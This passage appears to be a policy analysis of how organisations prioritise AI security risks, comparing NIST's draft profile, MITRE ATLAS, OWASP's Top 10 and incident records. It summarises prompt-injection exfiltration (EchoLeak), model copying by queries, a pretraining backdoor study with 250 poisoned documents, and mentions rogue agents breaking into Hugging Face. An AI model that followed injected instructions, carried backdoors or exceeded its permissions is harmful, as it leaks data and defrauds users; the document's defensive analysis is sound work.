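Megas and colleagues give a convincing reason for assigning the data inventory a priority of 1 under Secure. They want organisations to record where data came from, what consent or usage agreements apply, and how software alters the data during training. They add, "Modified data could indicate data poisoning has occurred". A hospital that kept these records could check whether someone had changed its scans.

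The draft grades the software inventory 2 under Secure because "Identifying systems that have embedded AI capabilities may not always be straightforward", especially in products from other companies. That reason concerns the difficulty of the work, which the grades are not supposed to measure. The draft's most useful advice on this inventory, to include models, keys, agents and their permissions, appears only under Defend. A company that used AI in its products but not in its security work might skip that column. Under Secure it would find only the phrase "Standard cybersecurity practices apply" and the comment about embedded AI.

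Ranking assets by importance also has priority level 2 under Secure, with the explanation that "New classifications will be needed for AI systems". Megas and colleagues reason that a training dataset affects how an AI system works and how vulnerable that system is, in a way with no close parallel in other software. They do not supply the new classifications, though an organisation could start with ENISA's six categories.

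A hospital that followed the priority levels strictly would finish its data inventory before deciding which data mattered most. That order makes some sense, because it can't rank assets it hasn't found. But a large hospital could take years to list everything, so it would do better to start with the systems that affect patients most.

### What reviewers objected to

NIST received more than 1,400 comments on the whole draft, according to its *Discussion Essay* (2026), which it wrote for a public meeting in April. Reviewers supported the idea of a profile but found the priority levels unclear. They asked for different names, an additional level, better definitions and an explanation of how the team had assigned the levels. They also asked what it meant for one outcome to have different levels in different focus areas.

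Most of these complaints were fair. The draft says it will give a reason for every 1 and 2, but some are missing. For example, understanding what stakeholders expect is rated 2 under Thwart, and the only explanation is the phrase about standard practices. "Foundational" is also a confusing name for the bottom level because it suggests work that should come first. Megas and colleagues had to add that it "does not equate to low priority".

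Giving one outcome several priority levels is easier to defend. An inventory of hardware, for instance, matters more to a company that needs to reserve computing power for its AI defences. But the draft doesn't rank the focus areas against one another, so a company with time for only one task can't tell whether a priority of 1 under Secure should come before a priority of 1 under Thwart.

Reviewers also disliked the phrase "Standard cybersecurity practices apply". In a regulated field such as medicine, standard practices may include specific legal requirements, and some reviewers thought the phrase hid differences between AI and other software. NIST wants to replace it with "No AI-specific cybersecurity program considerations were identified". The new wording is clumsier but more exact, because it leaves open what counts as standard.

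### Four ways forward

In April 2026 NIST put forward four options for the priority levels:

1. Keep the three levels, define them better and apply them consistently.
2. Add a fourth level for work that should come before everything else.
3. Replace the levels with a scale (minimal, significant or substantial) of how much AI changes ordinary security practice.
4. Remove the levels but keep the advice, explanations and references.

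NIST preferred the fourth option, citing the feedback so far. But none of the main themes in its summary of the comments is a request to remove the levels, and the reviewers it describes wanted to fix them. NIST may have concluded that the reviewers would never agree on a replacement, but it doesn't give this as a reason.

The third option would measure something different from priority. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), the slides for the April meeting, illustrates each option with the same outcome, managing identities and credentials. The draft gives this outcome a 1 under Secure because AI systems may need their own accounts so that the organisation can trace what they do. It also gives it a 1 under Thwart because AI will make it easier for attackers to get credentials.

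On the slide for the new scale, Secure becomes "minimal" and Thwart "substantial", although the draft gives AI-specific advice under Secure and refers readers to standard practices under Thwart. These sample grades may be placeholders. Even with more accurate grades, the scale could mislead a company that used it to set priorities, because an old problem, such as a reused password, can still be urgent.

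### Why NIST wants to drop the levels

NIST mainly argues that priorities differ between sectors such as health care, retail and critical infrastructure, which use AI in different ways and under different rules. It accepts that priorities can work well in a profile for one sector, but considers them hard to set for a technology that almost every sector uses. It also points out that its profiles for satellite networks and for positioning and navigation have no priorities. Those profiles are weak precedents because their readers are probably specialists who need less help deciding where to start.

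On 2 December 2026, NIST (2026) announced a revised profile for a single industry, semiconductor manufacturing, and listed the "removal of criticality tables" among the changes it had made in response to feedback. The announcement does not explain what was wrong with the tables. But if they graded outcomes by importance, as their name suggests, narrowing the audience to one industry was not enough to make them worth keeping.

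Another concern is that profiles may clash. A company that used two profiles with different scales would have to reconcile them, and its competitors might do so differently. The sector would then lose the common language that profiles are meant to provide. This would be inconvenient, but removing the levels might not preserve a common view of risk either, since every company would then set its own priorities.

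NIST also expects the priorities to become outdated quickly, as today's urgent AI task may soon be routine. Its catalogue of attacks on machine learning shows how fast the subject changes. In November 2026, less than two years after the 2025 edition by Vassilev and colleagues, NIST (2026) released a draft new edition that focuses on attacks on agents. This also shows that NIST can revise its guidance fairly often, so it could put a date on the priorities and review them every year or two. However, frequent changes would make the profile less stable, and NIST lists stability over time among the main themes of a January 2026 workshop on the draft profile.

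The last important argument is that the levels could affect budgets, because organisations may use the profile to justify spending requests. If a security manager considered an outcome critical but the profile gave it the lowest level, a finance director could cite the profile and refuse to pay. NIST doesn't mention that a manager could also cite the highest level, 1, to obtain money that the organisation would otherwise have spent elsewhere. Managers would lose that support if the levels were removed.

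### The case for keeping them

Organisations with little money or expertise most need guidance on what to do first. NIST accepts that priorities can help when resources are limited. Without them, a reader of the draft would face 106 outcomes in more than 70 pages of tables, with no indication of where to begin.

NIST replies that the advice and explanations in the tables will help organisations set their own priorities. That is reasonable for a company with a security team. A shop owner who has never heard of data poisoning cannot judge whether preventing it should come before replacing old passwords, and may do whatever is easiest or nothing at all. An imperfect default could help that owner more, especially as organisations can already change the grades under the draft.

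A beginner can't easily tell when the default is wrong. How much this matters depends on how well the draft's grades suit different organisations.

### The grades in a hospital and a small shop

Suppose the hospital builds and runs its own tumour detector and has a security team. A clothes shop with six employees rents a chatbot to answer customers' questions and uses sales software whose supplier keeps adding AI features.

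| Outcome | Draft grade | Hospital | Shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory of data | Secure 1 | About right, because it must be able to trace its scans | Too high, because it trains no models, though it should know which customer records the chatbot can read |
| Maps of network traffic | Secure 1 | About right, because the detector exchanges data with scanners and patient records | Too high for a business with a few computers |
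| Inventory of software | Secure 2 | About right | Too low, because it may not know which of its products contain AI |
| Inventory of suppliers' services | Secure 2 | About right | Too low, because suppliers run all its AI |
| Identities and credentials | Secure 1 | About right | About right, because the chatbot can look up orders |
| Identifying threats, including AI-written phishing | Thwart 1 | About right | About right, and possibly its main danger |

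These judgements are rough, but the grades clearly fit the hospital better than the shop. For network maps, the draft suggests sorting internal traffic by whether people, automatic processes or AI tools produced it, and keeping outside traffic separate. The hospital's network engineers could do this, but the shop would have to hire someone.

The comparison supports NIST's view that one set of priority levels cannot suit everyone. However, the priorities depend more on whether an organisation builds or rents its AI than on its sector. If the hospital rented its detector, it would have less need to trace training data and more need to examine its supplier. Separate priorities for health care and retail would therefore solve only part of the problem.

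NIST's other arguments matter less to the shop, which is unlikely to combine two profiles and whose owner doesn't have to persuade a finance director. Removing all the levels would do the hospital little harm, since its security team could set its own, but would leave the shop without a starting point.

Both should find out which of their products use AI, limit what each AI system can access, and teach staff to recognise phishing. NIST could publish a short list of such steps for everyone and leave organisations to rank the rest. Its second option comes close to this, provided that the new top level stays small, because a level with 40 outcomes would not help the shop much.

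Even with a good short list, the shop's owner has to check what the supplier allows the chatbot to do before deciding the order of the remaining work. If the chatbot can issue refunds, for example, manipulation might cost the shop more than a leak of its answers would.

AI might make this easier. *NIST Releases Draft AI Guide for CSF Analysis* (Vance, 2026) describes draft guidance on using AI to support CSF analysis and create profiles. A language model could ask the owner simple questions and suggest an order, but it would still need correct answers about the shop.

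### Where the profile stands

NIST held its three working sessions on 28 April, 5 May and 12 May 2026 and accepted written comments until 15 May. The next step was to complete an "initial public draft", which follows the preliminary draft of December 2025. The roadmap in NIST's slides also includes a third workshop and possibly a second public draft before the final version.

In November 2026 the project's web page still listed its status as "Reviewing Comments", with no newer draft and no announced decision on the priority levels. NIST's stated preference is therefore still to remove them, although the published draft contains them. An organisation that uses the draft now should treat the levels as suggestions that may be removed.

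The page is now titled NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, with "SI" standing for "super intelligence", which could confuse anyone looking for updates. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* explains that an executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to use this term instead of "artificial intelligence", but left existing legal definitions unchanged for now. The new name does not mean that NIST has limited the profile to more powerful systems.

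### Choosing controls by type of AI

NIST is also developing a companion series, Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS), based on how an organisation uses AI. Each overlay is a set of controls adapted to a particular situation. The controls come from SP 800-53, NIST's large catalogue of security and privacy controls, which many organisations already use.

NIST's slides list five planned publications:

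| Publication | Subject |
|---|---|
| IR 8605 | Overview and method |
| IR 8605A | Predictive AI, such as the tumour detector |
| IR 8605B | Generative AI, such as the shop's chatbot |
| IR 8605C | Development of secure AI systems |
| IR 8605D | Agents |

For each overlay, NIST describes a typical use, assesses the risks to an imaginary system of that kind, and selects and adapts controls to manage them. It also looks for risks the existing controls do not cover. The overlay for predictive AI considers two situations: the system uses an organisation's private data, or it takes input from the public. In both, the model may run on the organisation's own computers or in the cloud. NIST takes the attacks from the 2025 catalogue by Vassilev and colleagues.

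This approach should be more practical than the profile. A hospital might learn from the profile that it should manage its data throughout their life, whereas an overlay would point to particular controls. Grouping systems by use also removes some irrelevant threats. For example, the tumour detector does not read instructions, so its owner can largely ignore prompt injection, which should be a main concern with a purchasing agent.

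The type of AI is a much weaker guide to the harm an attack could do. A model that forecasts the shop's sales is also predictive AI working on private data, so it would fall under the same overlay as the tumour detector. Poisoning the sales model might leave the shop with unsold coats, but a poisoned detector could miss a patient's cancer. The hospital would have good reason to spend far more on the same controls, though it cannot work out how much more from NIST's imaginary system.

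The overlays are also unlikely to help the smallest organisations. NIST assumes that users already have a security programme, controls in place and a way to monitor them, know SP 800-53, and have decided how much risk they will accept. The hospital might meet these conditions, but the shop almost certainly would not. In April 2026 NIST was still drafting the overview and the overlay for predictive AI, and planned to publish the series during 2026 and early 2027.

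## Ranking from attacks with MITRE ATLAS, OWASP and incidents

The software security foundation OWASP has published a set of priorities for applications that use language models since 2023, although NIST doubts that one set can suit every organisation. OWASP's Top 10 starts from what goes wrong in these applications rather than from a list of their assets. ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI, also starts from what goes wrong, but it does not rank the attacks by importance. A team can use either one to find threats before it has listed its assets. It can also use records of past attacks to judge which threats are likely, which is hard to do from a list of assets.

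### How MITRE arranges ATLAS

MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. Each is a table whose columns are tactics, the attacker's goals, and the entries in each column are techniques for achieving them. According to *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide from the security training company CyberDefenders, 14 of the 16 tactics in ATLAS, such as getting a first foothold or stealing data, come from ATT&CK. The other two are specific to AI. "AI model access" covers the level of access an attacker gets to the model, from sending it queries to holding its weights. "AI attack staging" covers preparations, such as building a copy of the model to practise on.

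ATLAS also contains case studies that list the techniques in the order the attackers used them. In one from 2020, Microsoft's own testers attacked a model that approved requests for cloud computing resources. They queried the model until they could build a working copy, found inputs that the copy misjudged, and used these to make the real model approve requests it should have refused. A defender can check whether anyone would have noticed each step. An asset list would have included the model but would not have shown how harmless-looking queries could lead to a wrong decision.

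| | September 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tactics | 15 | 16 |
| Techniques | 66 | About 101 |
| Techniques and sub-techniques together | 112 | About 170 |
| Mitigations (controls) | 26 | 35 |
| Case studies | 33 | 57 |

The earlier figures come from MITRE's *Updates* (2025). The later ones come from CyberDefenders, except the number of mitigations, which comes from the training company EC-Council. MITRE now releases a new version every month, so the totals are probably higher today.

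ATLAS grew partly because more people were contributing, so its growth does not show that attacks became more common at the same rate. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that a project with 16 partner organisations added more than 20 new case studies and more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques. Five of the partners are banks and only one is a health-care company, so ATLAS may reflect attacks on banks better than attacks on hospitals.

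In September 2025 MITRE began grading each technique's "maturity", which it defines as the level of evidence behind the technique's use. A "feasible" technique has worked in research, a "demonstrated" one has worked in a test on a realistic system, and a "realized" one has been used in a real attack. Users can filter the table by grade to help set priorities.

This helps more with ranking than ENISA did, but the grades reflect the evidence for a technique rather than its likelihood. A single old incident is enough to make a technique "realized". In 2016, for instance, users fed abuse to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, and Microsoft withdrew it within about a day. The incident proves that people will poison a model through its live inputs, but a company whose model doesn't learn from its users can ignore the technique. Criminals may also be about to adopt a technique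 that has so far worked only in research.

MITRE links its mitigations to the techniques they counter, so a team can look up possible controls for an attack, but it doesn't say which to put in place first. A team using ATLAS also needs to check ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue, because MITRE puts some attacks involving AI there. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists AI-focused techniques and an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems among the October 2026 additions to ATT&CK.

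### How OWASP orders its Top 10

OWASP's first two lists for language-model applications, from 2023 and 2025, relied on practitioners' judgement. OWASP (2024) said it produced the 2025 list through brainstorming, voting and feedback from people who protect such applications.

For the 2026 edition, published in August, OWASP kept the vote but checked it against records of what had gone wrong. According to the software security company ReversingLabs, the project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm involving AI. It then built programs to classify them, and 6,639 (86%) had enough detail. The vote of hundreds of practitioners counts for three-quarters of the final ranking, and the records count for one-quarter.

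Suppose that each risk had a score out of 100 from the vote, *V*, and another from the records, *D*. The combined score would be

0.75*V* + 0.25*D*

In a hypothetical example, a risk with the highest possible vote and no recorded incidents would score 75. A risk with a vote of 60 and the highest possible incident score would rank lower, at 70. OWASP weighted the votes this heavily so that one unusual year of data could not override the practitioners' collective judgement.

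Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an article from another security company, lists all the changes in rank. The last column of the table below matches each risk to the assets it mainly involves.

| Risk | 2025 | 2026 | Main assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | Inputs, retrieved documents, memory |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | Personal and company data, credentials |
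| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 | Tools and permissions |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 | Software libraries, borrowed models and datasets |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 | Training data, weights |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 6 | Computing power and the budget for it |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | Outputs |
| Hidden context exposure (previously system prompt leakage) | 7 | 8 | System prompts, tool definitions |
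| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | 9 | Searchable document stores |
| Improper output handling | 5 | 10 | Outputs and the programs that receive them |

Excessive agency means that a model has more tools, permissions or independence than its task requires. It rose because companies now use agents where they once used simple chatbots, and the vote and the records largely agree on its rank. Unbounded consumption rose even further. A single request to an agent can set off dozens of operations, and the owner pays for all of them.

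A risk can fall in rank without shrinking. Improper output handling dropped five places in OWASP's list because other risks had become more urgent, yet OWASP widened its entry that same year. The drop would give a company no reason to remove controls it already had for that risk.

The 2023 edition also listed model theft separately, in tenth place. OWASP now covers copying a model through its answers under "unbounded consumption". RAND put theft of the weights first. Both choices make sense, because RAND was writing about the few developers with the most capable models, while many of the companies that use OWASP's list rent theirs.

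OWASP published its first separate Top 10 for agents in December 2025. OWASP (2025) credits more than 100 contributors and a review by a board of experts, and the order seems to rest on their judgement. The first three entries are hijacking an agent's goals, misusing its tools, and abusing its identity and privileges. Memory poisoning is sixth, and insecure communication between agents is seventh. According to Invicti, the older list covers the model as a component of an application, while the new one covers it as an actor. The purchasing agent's owner would therefore need both lists.

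### The case for starting from attacks

The best argument for ranking from attacks is that it uses evidence about what attackers do. A team that starts from assets may spend weeks on a threat that nobody has ever carried out. Teams can use attack records to avoid this, and also to check expert judgement. In the 2026 vote, practitioners ranked misinformation near the bottom, but it was near the top in the incident records. Invicti suggests that many teams still think of misinformation as a wrong answer on a screen, whereas an agent may act on that answer. For example, a coding assistant might report a flaw that doesn't exist, and an engineer might spend three hours looking for it.

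Attack lists are also easier to keep current than asset classifications. MITRE can add a technique within a month, while ENISA's 2020 list still has no entry for prompts.

Small organisations benefit most from this approach. The clothes shop with the rented chatbot could use OWASP's first three entries to ask whether customers can manipulate the chatbot, what private information it can reveal and what it can do. Those questions suit the shop better than NIST's draft grades, which gave high priority to data inventories and network maps.

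MITRE's partners have prepared scripted tests of prompt injection against company chatbots. A successful test attack on the shop's own chatbot would be better evidence that it is vulnerable than any number of incidents elsewhere.

### What an incident count leaves out

A count of incidents is not a likelihood. The number of public records for one type of incident is roughly

*R* = *N* × *p* × *s*

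where *N* is the number of systems exposed, *p* is the average number of incidents per system in a year and *s* is the share of incidents that become public. A team needs *p* to grade likelihood, but a database supplies only *R*.

For example, suppose there were 200 public incidents in a year among a million customer-service chatbots, and 20 among 2,000 agents that can make payments. If every incident became public, the rate would be 0.02% for chatbots and 1% for agents. An agent's risk of an incident would be 50 times a chatbot's, even though agents had only a tenth as many incidents.

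The share of incidents that becomes public varies widely. Privacy laws often force companies to report leaks of personal data, whereas a developer might keep quiet about stolen weights. New threats have no record of incidents. OWASP placed "rogue agents" last in its list for agents, seven months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

Prompt injection shows how hard incident counts are to interpret. OWASP has ranked it first in every edition of its top ten, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would have missed the list on incidents alone. OWASP attributes this to teams working hard to prevent it, so fewer successful attacks reach the public databases.

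That is plausible, but anyone could use the same argument to explain away a low count for a risk they favour. It also fits awkwardly with what Steve Wilson, the project's founder, told ReversingLabs: attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. The low count may be partly due to how incidents are classified. If hidden instructions cause a chatbot to reveal customer records, someone could reasonably record the incident as a leak.

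If OWASP is right, the low count comes from systems that already have defences, so it measures residual risk. A company deciding whether to pay for those defences needs to know the risk without them, which could be much higher.

The records also mix attacks with vulnerabilities and exercises. A vulnerability database lists flaws found in a product, whether or not an attacker ever used them, so the 7,714 "incidents" are not necessarily all attacks. ATLAS's case studies include exercises such as Microsoft's. The voters have biases too, because companies that sell AI security products sponsor OWASP's project and some contributors may worry most about the risks they work on.

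Finally, a list of attacks does not describe the system under attack. An August 2026 opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine sets out four questions for threat modelling: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the work was good enough. It uses ATLAS and OWASP's lists only to answer what can go wrong, and suggests MAESTRO's layers for describing what the team is working on.

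OWASP's main advice to developers is to assume that someone will fool the model, and to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when this happens. Here too, developers first have to list the files, tools and accounts that the model can reach.

Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, disagrees with the advice. He told ReversingLabs that restricting agents stops them from finding and repairing their own security gaps, and that fast feedback works better than more approval steps. His approach might suit an agent that repairs software in a test environment, where mistakes are easy to undo. But if the purchasing agent pays a fraudster, the money may be impossible to recover, so a spending limit is worth some lost flexibility.

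### Three incidents on the asset map

| Incident | Asset first affected | Stage | Harm | Would an asset list have flagged it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultralytics package, December 2024 | The supplier's system for building and releasing software | Development | Users' computers mined cryptocurrency for the attackers | Partly. ENISA lists software libraries, but a user's inventory would not include the supplier's build system |
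| EchoLeak, 2025 | Text that Microsoft 365 Copilot retrieves | Operation | A possible leak of company data, with no known victims | Not ENISA's 2020 list, but a list with live inputs would have |
| Binance theft, October 2026 | Probably people, through sham job interviews | Operation | A loss of about $6.3 billion | Yes for people. For the AI tool, only if Binance had listed its internal tools and what they could do |

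In December 2024 attackers tampered with the automated process that packages Ultralytics' popular software for recognising objects in images, adding harmful code that was not in the public source code. According to an analysis by the Python Package Index, the public store that distributed the package, the attackers later released more harmful versions using an access token that was still valid. If Ultralytics had kept an inventory of its credentials, it might have remembered to cancel the token.

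A customer with a bill of materials could have quickly found every computer that installed a bad version. Checking the package's hash would not have helped, because the attackers altered the package before the store published its hash. The harm was fairly mild, but code on a training computer can often read the data and weights stored there. A hospital would therefore need to know which computer had installed the package before it could judge the impact.

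EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails and files. Researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions, which Copilot might retrieve when the employee later asked about something related. Copilot could then write an answer that sent private data to the outsider without the employee clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that no customers had been affected.

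The Intel method would have accurately described the outsider as someone who can contribute to the inputs without reading them. The flaw involves prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information and improper output handling, which are now first, second and tenth on OWASP's list. A team that worked down the list and ran out of time might never reach the output controls, even though blocking the last step would have kept the data inside the company.

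The FBI blamed North Korea for the theft from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, as The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft...* (November 2026). Binance's own investigation described months of preparation, including the sham interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool (Futurism, November 2026).

How much the tool mattered is disputed. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (November 2026), the security executive Ori Segal argues that Binance's tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. His point usefully corrects any account that treats the theft as an attack by AI. But the newest step in an attack is not necessarily the decisive one. If the tool gave the thieves access they could not have got otherwise, limiting its permissions should have come first. If it only saved them time,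 staff training and stricter approval of large transfers would probably have done more. An incident database that recorded the theft simply as "AI-related" would not show this difference.

### An experiment with 250 poisoned documents

Experiments can supply some evidence where few incidents have been recorded. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published the largest study at that point of poisoning during pretraining. In this stage, a language model learns from a huge collection of text, much of it from the public web.

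In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (weights). Larger models were normally trained on more text, up to about 260 billion tokens for the largest.

The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each model's training data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. They wanted the model to write normally until the trigger appeared, and then to produce gibberish. They compared the perplexity (unpredictability) of the model's writing with and without the trigger, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

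The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at all four model sizes, and perplexity rose by more than 200 by the end of training. The number of documents needed stayed about the same even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model, that share would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the average length used in the experiment. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the data.

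For the model sizes tested, a team should therefore grade the likelihood of poisoning by whether an attacker can get a few hundred documents into the collection. Model size no longer justifies a lower grade, as it did when larger models were assumed to be harder to poison. The asset inventory can help with this if it records where the data came from. A developer who gathers text from websites that anyone can edit might move the grade from low to medium. The hospital has less reason to change its grade, because few outsiders can add scans to its collection and the experiment did not test images.

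A high grade would require evidence that attackers are trying this, which a laboratory experiment cannot provide. Anthropic also notes that nobody knows whether the pattern holds for models above 13 billion parameters or for more harmful behaviour during pretraining. Producing gibberish is a nuisance, but far less dangerous than writing code with hidden flaws. Anthropic adds that an attacker's main difficulty is getting a chosen page into the training data. Someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer.

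Two further tests affect the grade in opposite directions. In one, the researchers planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened it. In the other, they poisoned fine-tuning, a later stage in which developers shape a model's behaviour with a smaller set of chosen examples. The trigger made an 8-billion-parameter model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share. An attacker would need access to the fine-tuning data, but developers often get it from outside contractors, so the hospital's worry about a bribed labeller applies to language models too.

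OWASP's next list moved poisoning from fourth to fifth because excessive agency had overtaken it, so the drop need not conflict with the experiment. Incident databases are poorly suited to measuring poisoning, because a backdoor can go unnoticed for years if nobody uses the trigger.

### Which assets attackers reach most often

OWASP classified its records by risk, not by asset, so any conclusion about assets requires some translation.

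| Assets | What the evidence suggests | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Misinformation is near the top of the incident record | Many wrong answers involve no attacker |
| Personal and company data | Disclosure is second on OWASP's list, and the vote and the records agree | Companies often have to report leaks |
| Tools and permissions | Excessive agency is third, with support from the records | The number of agents in use has grown |
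| Inputs | Prompt injection misses the top ten on incidents alone | Defences may stop many attacks, and some may count as leaks |
| Training data and weights | Poisoning is fifth on OWASP's list | Backdoors and thefts may stay hidden |
| People and ordinary infrastructure | Neither has an entry of its own on OWASP's list | The project collected only incidents involving AI |

Recorded harm is concentrated in systems already in use. Outputs, live data and permissions matter most during operation, but ENISA assigned no data assets to that stage. An organisation using ENISA's list would therefore have the least guidance for the stage with the most recorded harm.

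The last row may cover the largest category of attacks. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, most of the reported attacks were on ordinary computer infrastructure, and the Binance theft appears to have started with people. AI incident databases are likely to miss such attacks unless someone decides that AI was involved, even when the eventual target is an AI system.

These comparisons would be easier if incident databases recorded the lifecycle stage of each attack, the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, the first asset affected and the controls already in place. NIST's November 2026 draft catalogue arranges attacks partly by lifecycle stage and by the same details about the attacker. With such records, a hospital could look for incidents at organisations like itself. To turn a count of these incidents into a likelihood, it would still need to estimate how many such organisations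 had avoided an incident.

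## The frameworks compared on one example system

The eight approaches described so far differ in what a team must analyse, who must do the work, and how much they help set priorities.

| Approach | Unit of analysis | Lifecycle stages | Do people count as assets? | Who has to act | Does it rank anything? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENISA's 2020 list | Type of asset | 12, without retirement | Yes | Nobody, but any team may use it | No |
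| STRIDE-AI | Way an asset can fail | Requirements to maintenance | Yes, but without detailed analysis | Asset owners and security analysts | Threats, from an expert's grades |
| ThreatFinderAI | Labelled part of a diagram | Depends on the threat collection | Yes | The tool's user | Losses, from the user's estimates |
| Intel's method | Attacker's access to a type of asset | 3: data collection, training, deployment | No | The product's security team | No |
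| RAND's security levels | Route to stealing the weights | None | No, only as a way in | The developer of the weights | Attackers, by their resources |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Duty | 5, with retirement | Unclear, because ETSI doesn't define "asset" | Developers, system operators, data custodians | No |
| NIST's draft profile | Security outcome | None | Yes | The whole organisation, voluntarily | Outcomes, in three levels that NIST has proposed removing |
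| ATLAS and OWASP's Top 10 | Attack or risk | None | No | Developers and defenders, voluntarily | OWASP ranks risks; ATLAS doesn't |

The rankings in the last column cannot replace one another. For example, NIST graded tasks, while OWASP ranks dangers. Neither uses facts about the company.

### An insurer's claims assistant

Suppose an insurer uses an AI assistant to handle small claims. A customer sends in photographs and a repair bill. The assistant searches an index of the company's documents for the policy and any earlier letters, decides whether the policy covers the damage, and can pay up to €2,000 without approval. Larger claims go to an employee. The insurer built the assistant on an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) and fine-tuned it on past claims. The assistant runs on the insurer's own servers and uses many third-party software libraries.

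| Approach | Assets it would bring up | Assets it would miss or barely cover |
|---|---|---|
| ENISA's 2020 list | Past claims, tuned model, libraries, document index, the model's publisher, staff | Payment tool, system prompt, live messages, logs |
| STRIDE-AI | Past claims, tuned model, the assistant's decisions | Payment tool, system prompt, staff |
| ThreatFinderAI | Whatever the user draws and labels | Anything the user leaves out of the drawing |
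| Intel's method | Live messages, retrieved documents, system prompt, requests to the payment tool, past claims, weights | Staff, libraries, servers |
| RAND's security levels | Tuned weights | Almost everything else, except as a route to the weights |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Datasets, models, prompts, interfaces | Anything the insurer forgets, because the standard has no list to check against |
| NIST's draft profile | Data, software, suppliers, staff | The assistant's permissions, which appear only in advice on using AI for defence |
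| ATLAS and OWASP's Top 10 | Live messages, document index, payment tool, customer files, libraries, past claims | Staff and ordinary servers |

An approach may list an asset but describe a different use of it. ENISA's entry for "data indexes" describes a conventional index that sorts records by the value of a field, and assigns it to three stages before training. The insurer's assistant, however, searches its index for every claim. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues' approach fits this use better because it treats search results as part of the model's input. Anyone who can get a letter into the index can therefore add text to the assistant's prompt.

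The payment tool is the asset most likely to cost the insurer money directly, and ENISA has no entry for it. An analyst using ThreatFinderAI could draw the tool and give it the nearest available label, but would then get suggested threats for that label, and these might have nothing to do with payments.

The original model's weights are already public, but the tuned copy may contain traces of customers' claims, so it still needs some protection. Fine-tuning makes the insurer a developer as well as a system operator under ETSI's definitions, so it has both sets of duties.

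### Four threats and three rankings

The insurer's team has narrowed its list to four threats. All the figures are invented.

- **A. Prompt injection.** Hidden text in a repair bill persuades the assistant to make a false payment. This happens 20 times a year and costs €2,000 each time.
- **B. Poisoned fine-tuning data.** Someone alters past claims so that the tuned model approves a certain kind of fraud. This happens 0.02 times a year (once in 50 years) and costs €800,000.
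- **C. A leak of customer files.** This happens 0.1 times a year and costs €3 million.
- **D. A compromised software library.** This happens 0.3 times a year and costs €400,000 for investigation and rebuilding. Any resulting leak counts under C.

The simplest ranking multiplies likelihood by cost to get an expected yearly loss. A risk matrix uses grades instead:

| Grade | Times a year | Cost each time |
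|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.05 | Below €1,000 |
| 2 | 0.05 to 0.2 | €1,000 to €10,000 |
| 3 | 0.2 to 1 | €10,000 to €100,000 |
| 4 | 1 to 10 | €100,000 to €1 million |
| 5 | Above 10 | Above €1 million |

The third method is the risk priority number from failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which multiplies grades for occurrence, severity and difficulty of detection. The occurrence and severity grades are the same as in the matrix. The team gives B a 5 for difficulty of detection because a backdoor can stay hidden for years. A gets a 3 because a false payment looks like a genuine one. C and D each get a 2.

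| Threat | Expected yearly loss | Matrix score | FMEA number |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Prompt injection | €40,000 | 5 × 2 = 10 | 5 × 2 × 3 = **30** |
| B. Poisoned data | €16,000 | 1 × 4 = 4 | 1 × 4 × 5 = 20 |
| C. Leak of files | **€300,000** | 2 × 5 = 10 | 2 × 5 × 2 = 20 |
| D. Compromised library | €120,000 | 3 × 4 = **12** | 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 |

Each method puts a different threat first, although all three use the same estimates of likelihood and cost.

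The matrix ranks D above C because its grades understate the difference in impact much more than the difference in likelihood. D happens three times as often as C, but its likelihood grade is only 1.5 times as high. C costs 7.5 times as much as D, but its impact grade is only 1.25 times as high.

A ranks first by FMEA number because of a single detection grade. If the team judged false payments as easy to notice as a leak, A's number would fall from 30 to 20 and D would lead with 24. Using the detection grade may also count the same harm twice. A leak that nobody notices for a year costs more than one that the insurer stops in an hour, so a good estimate of C's cost already reflects how hard leaks are to detect.

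Expected loss is the best of the three for this insurer, but it ignores how losses are spread over time. C would cost nothing in about nine years out of ten, while A would cost around €40,000 every year, so managers might reasonably feel that A was the real problem. Expected loss also treats one leak as equivalent to 1,500 false payments. Those payments would be spread over 75 years at 20 a year, but a single loss of €3 million could ruin a small company. That danger is a further reason to put C first, as is the harm to customers, which the insurer's own costs may not reflect.

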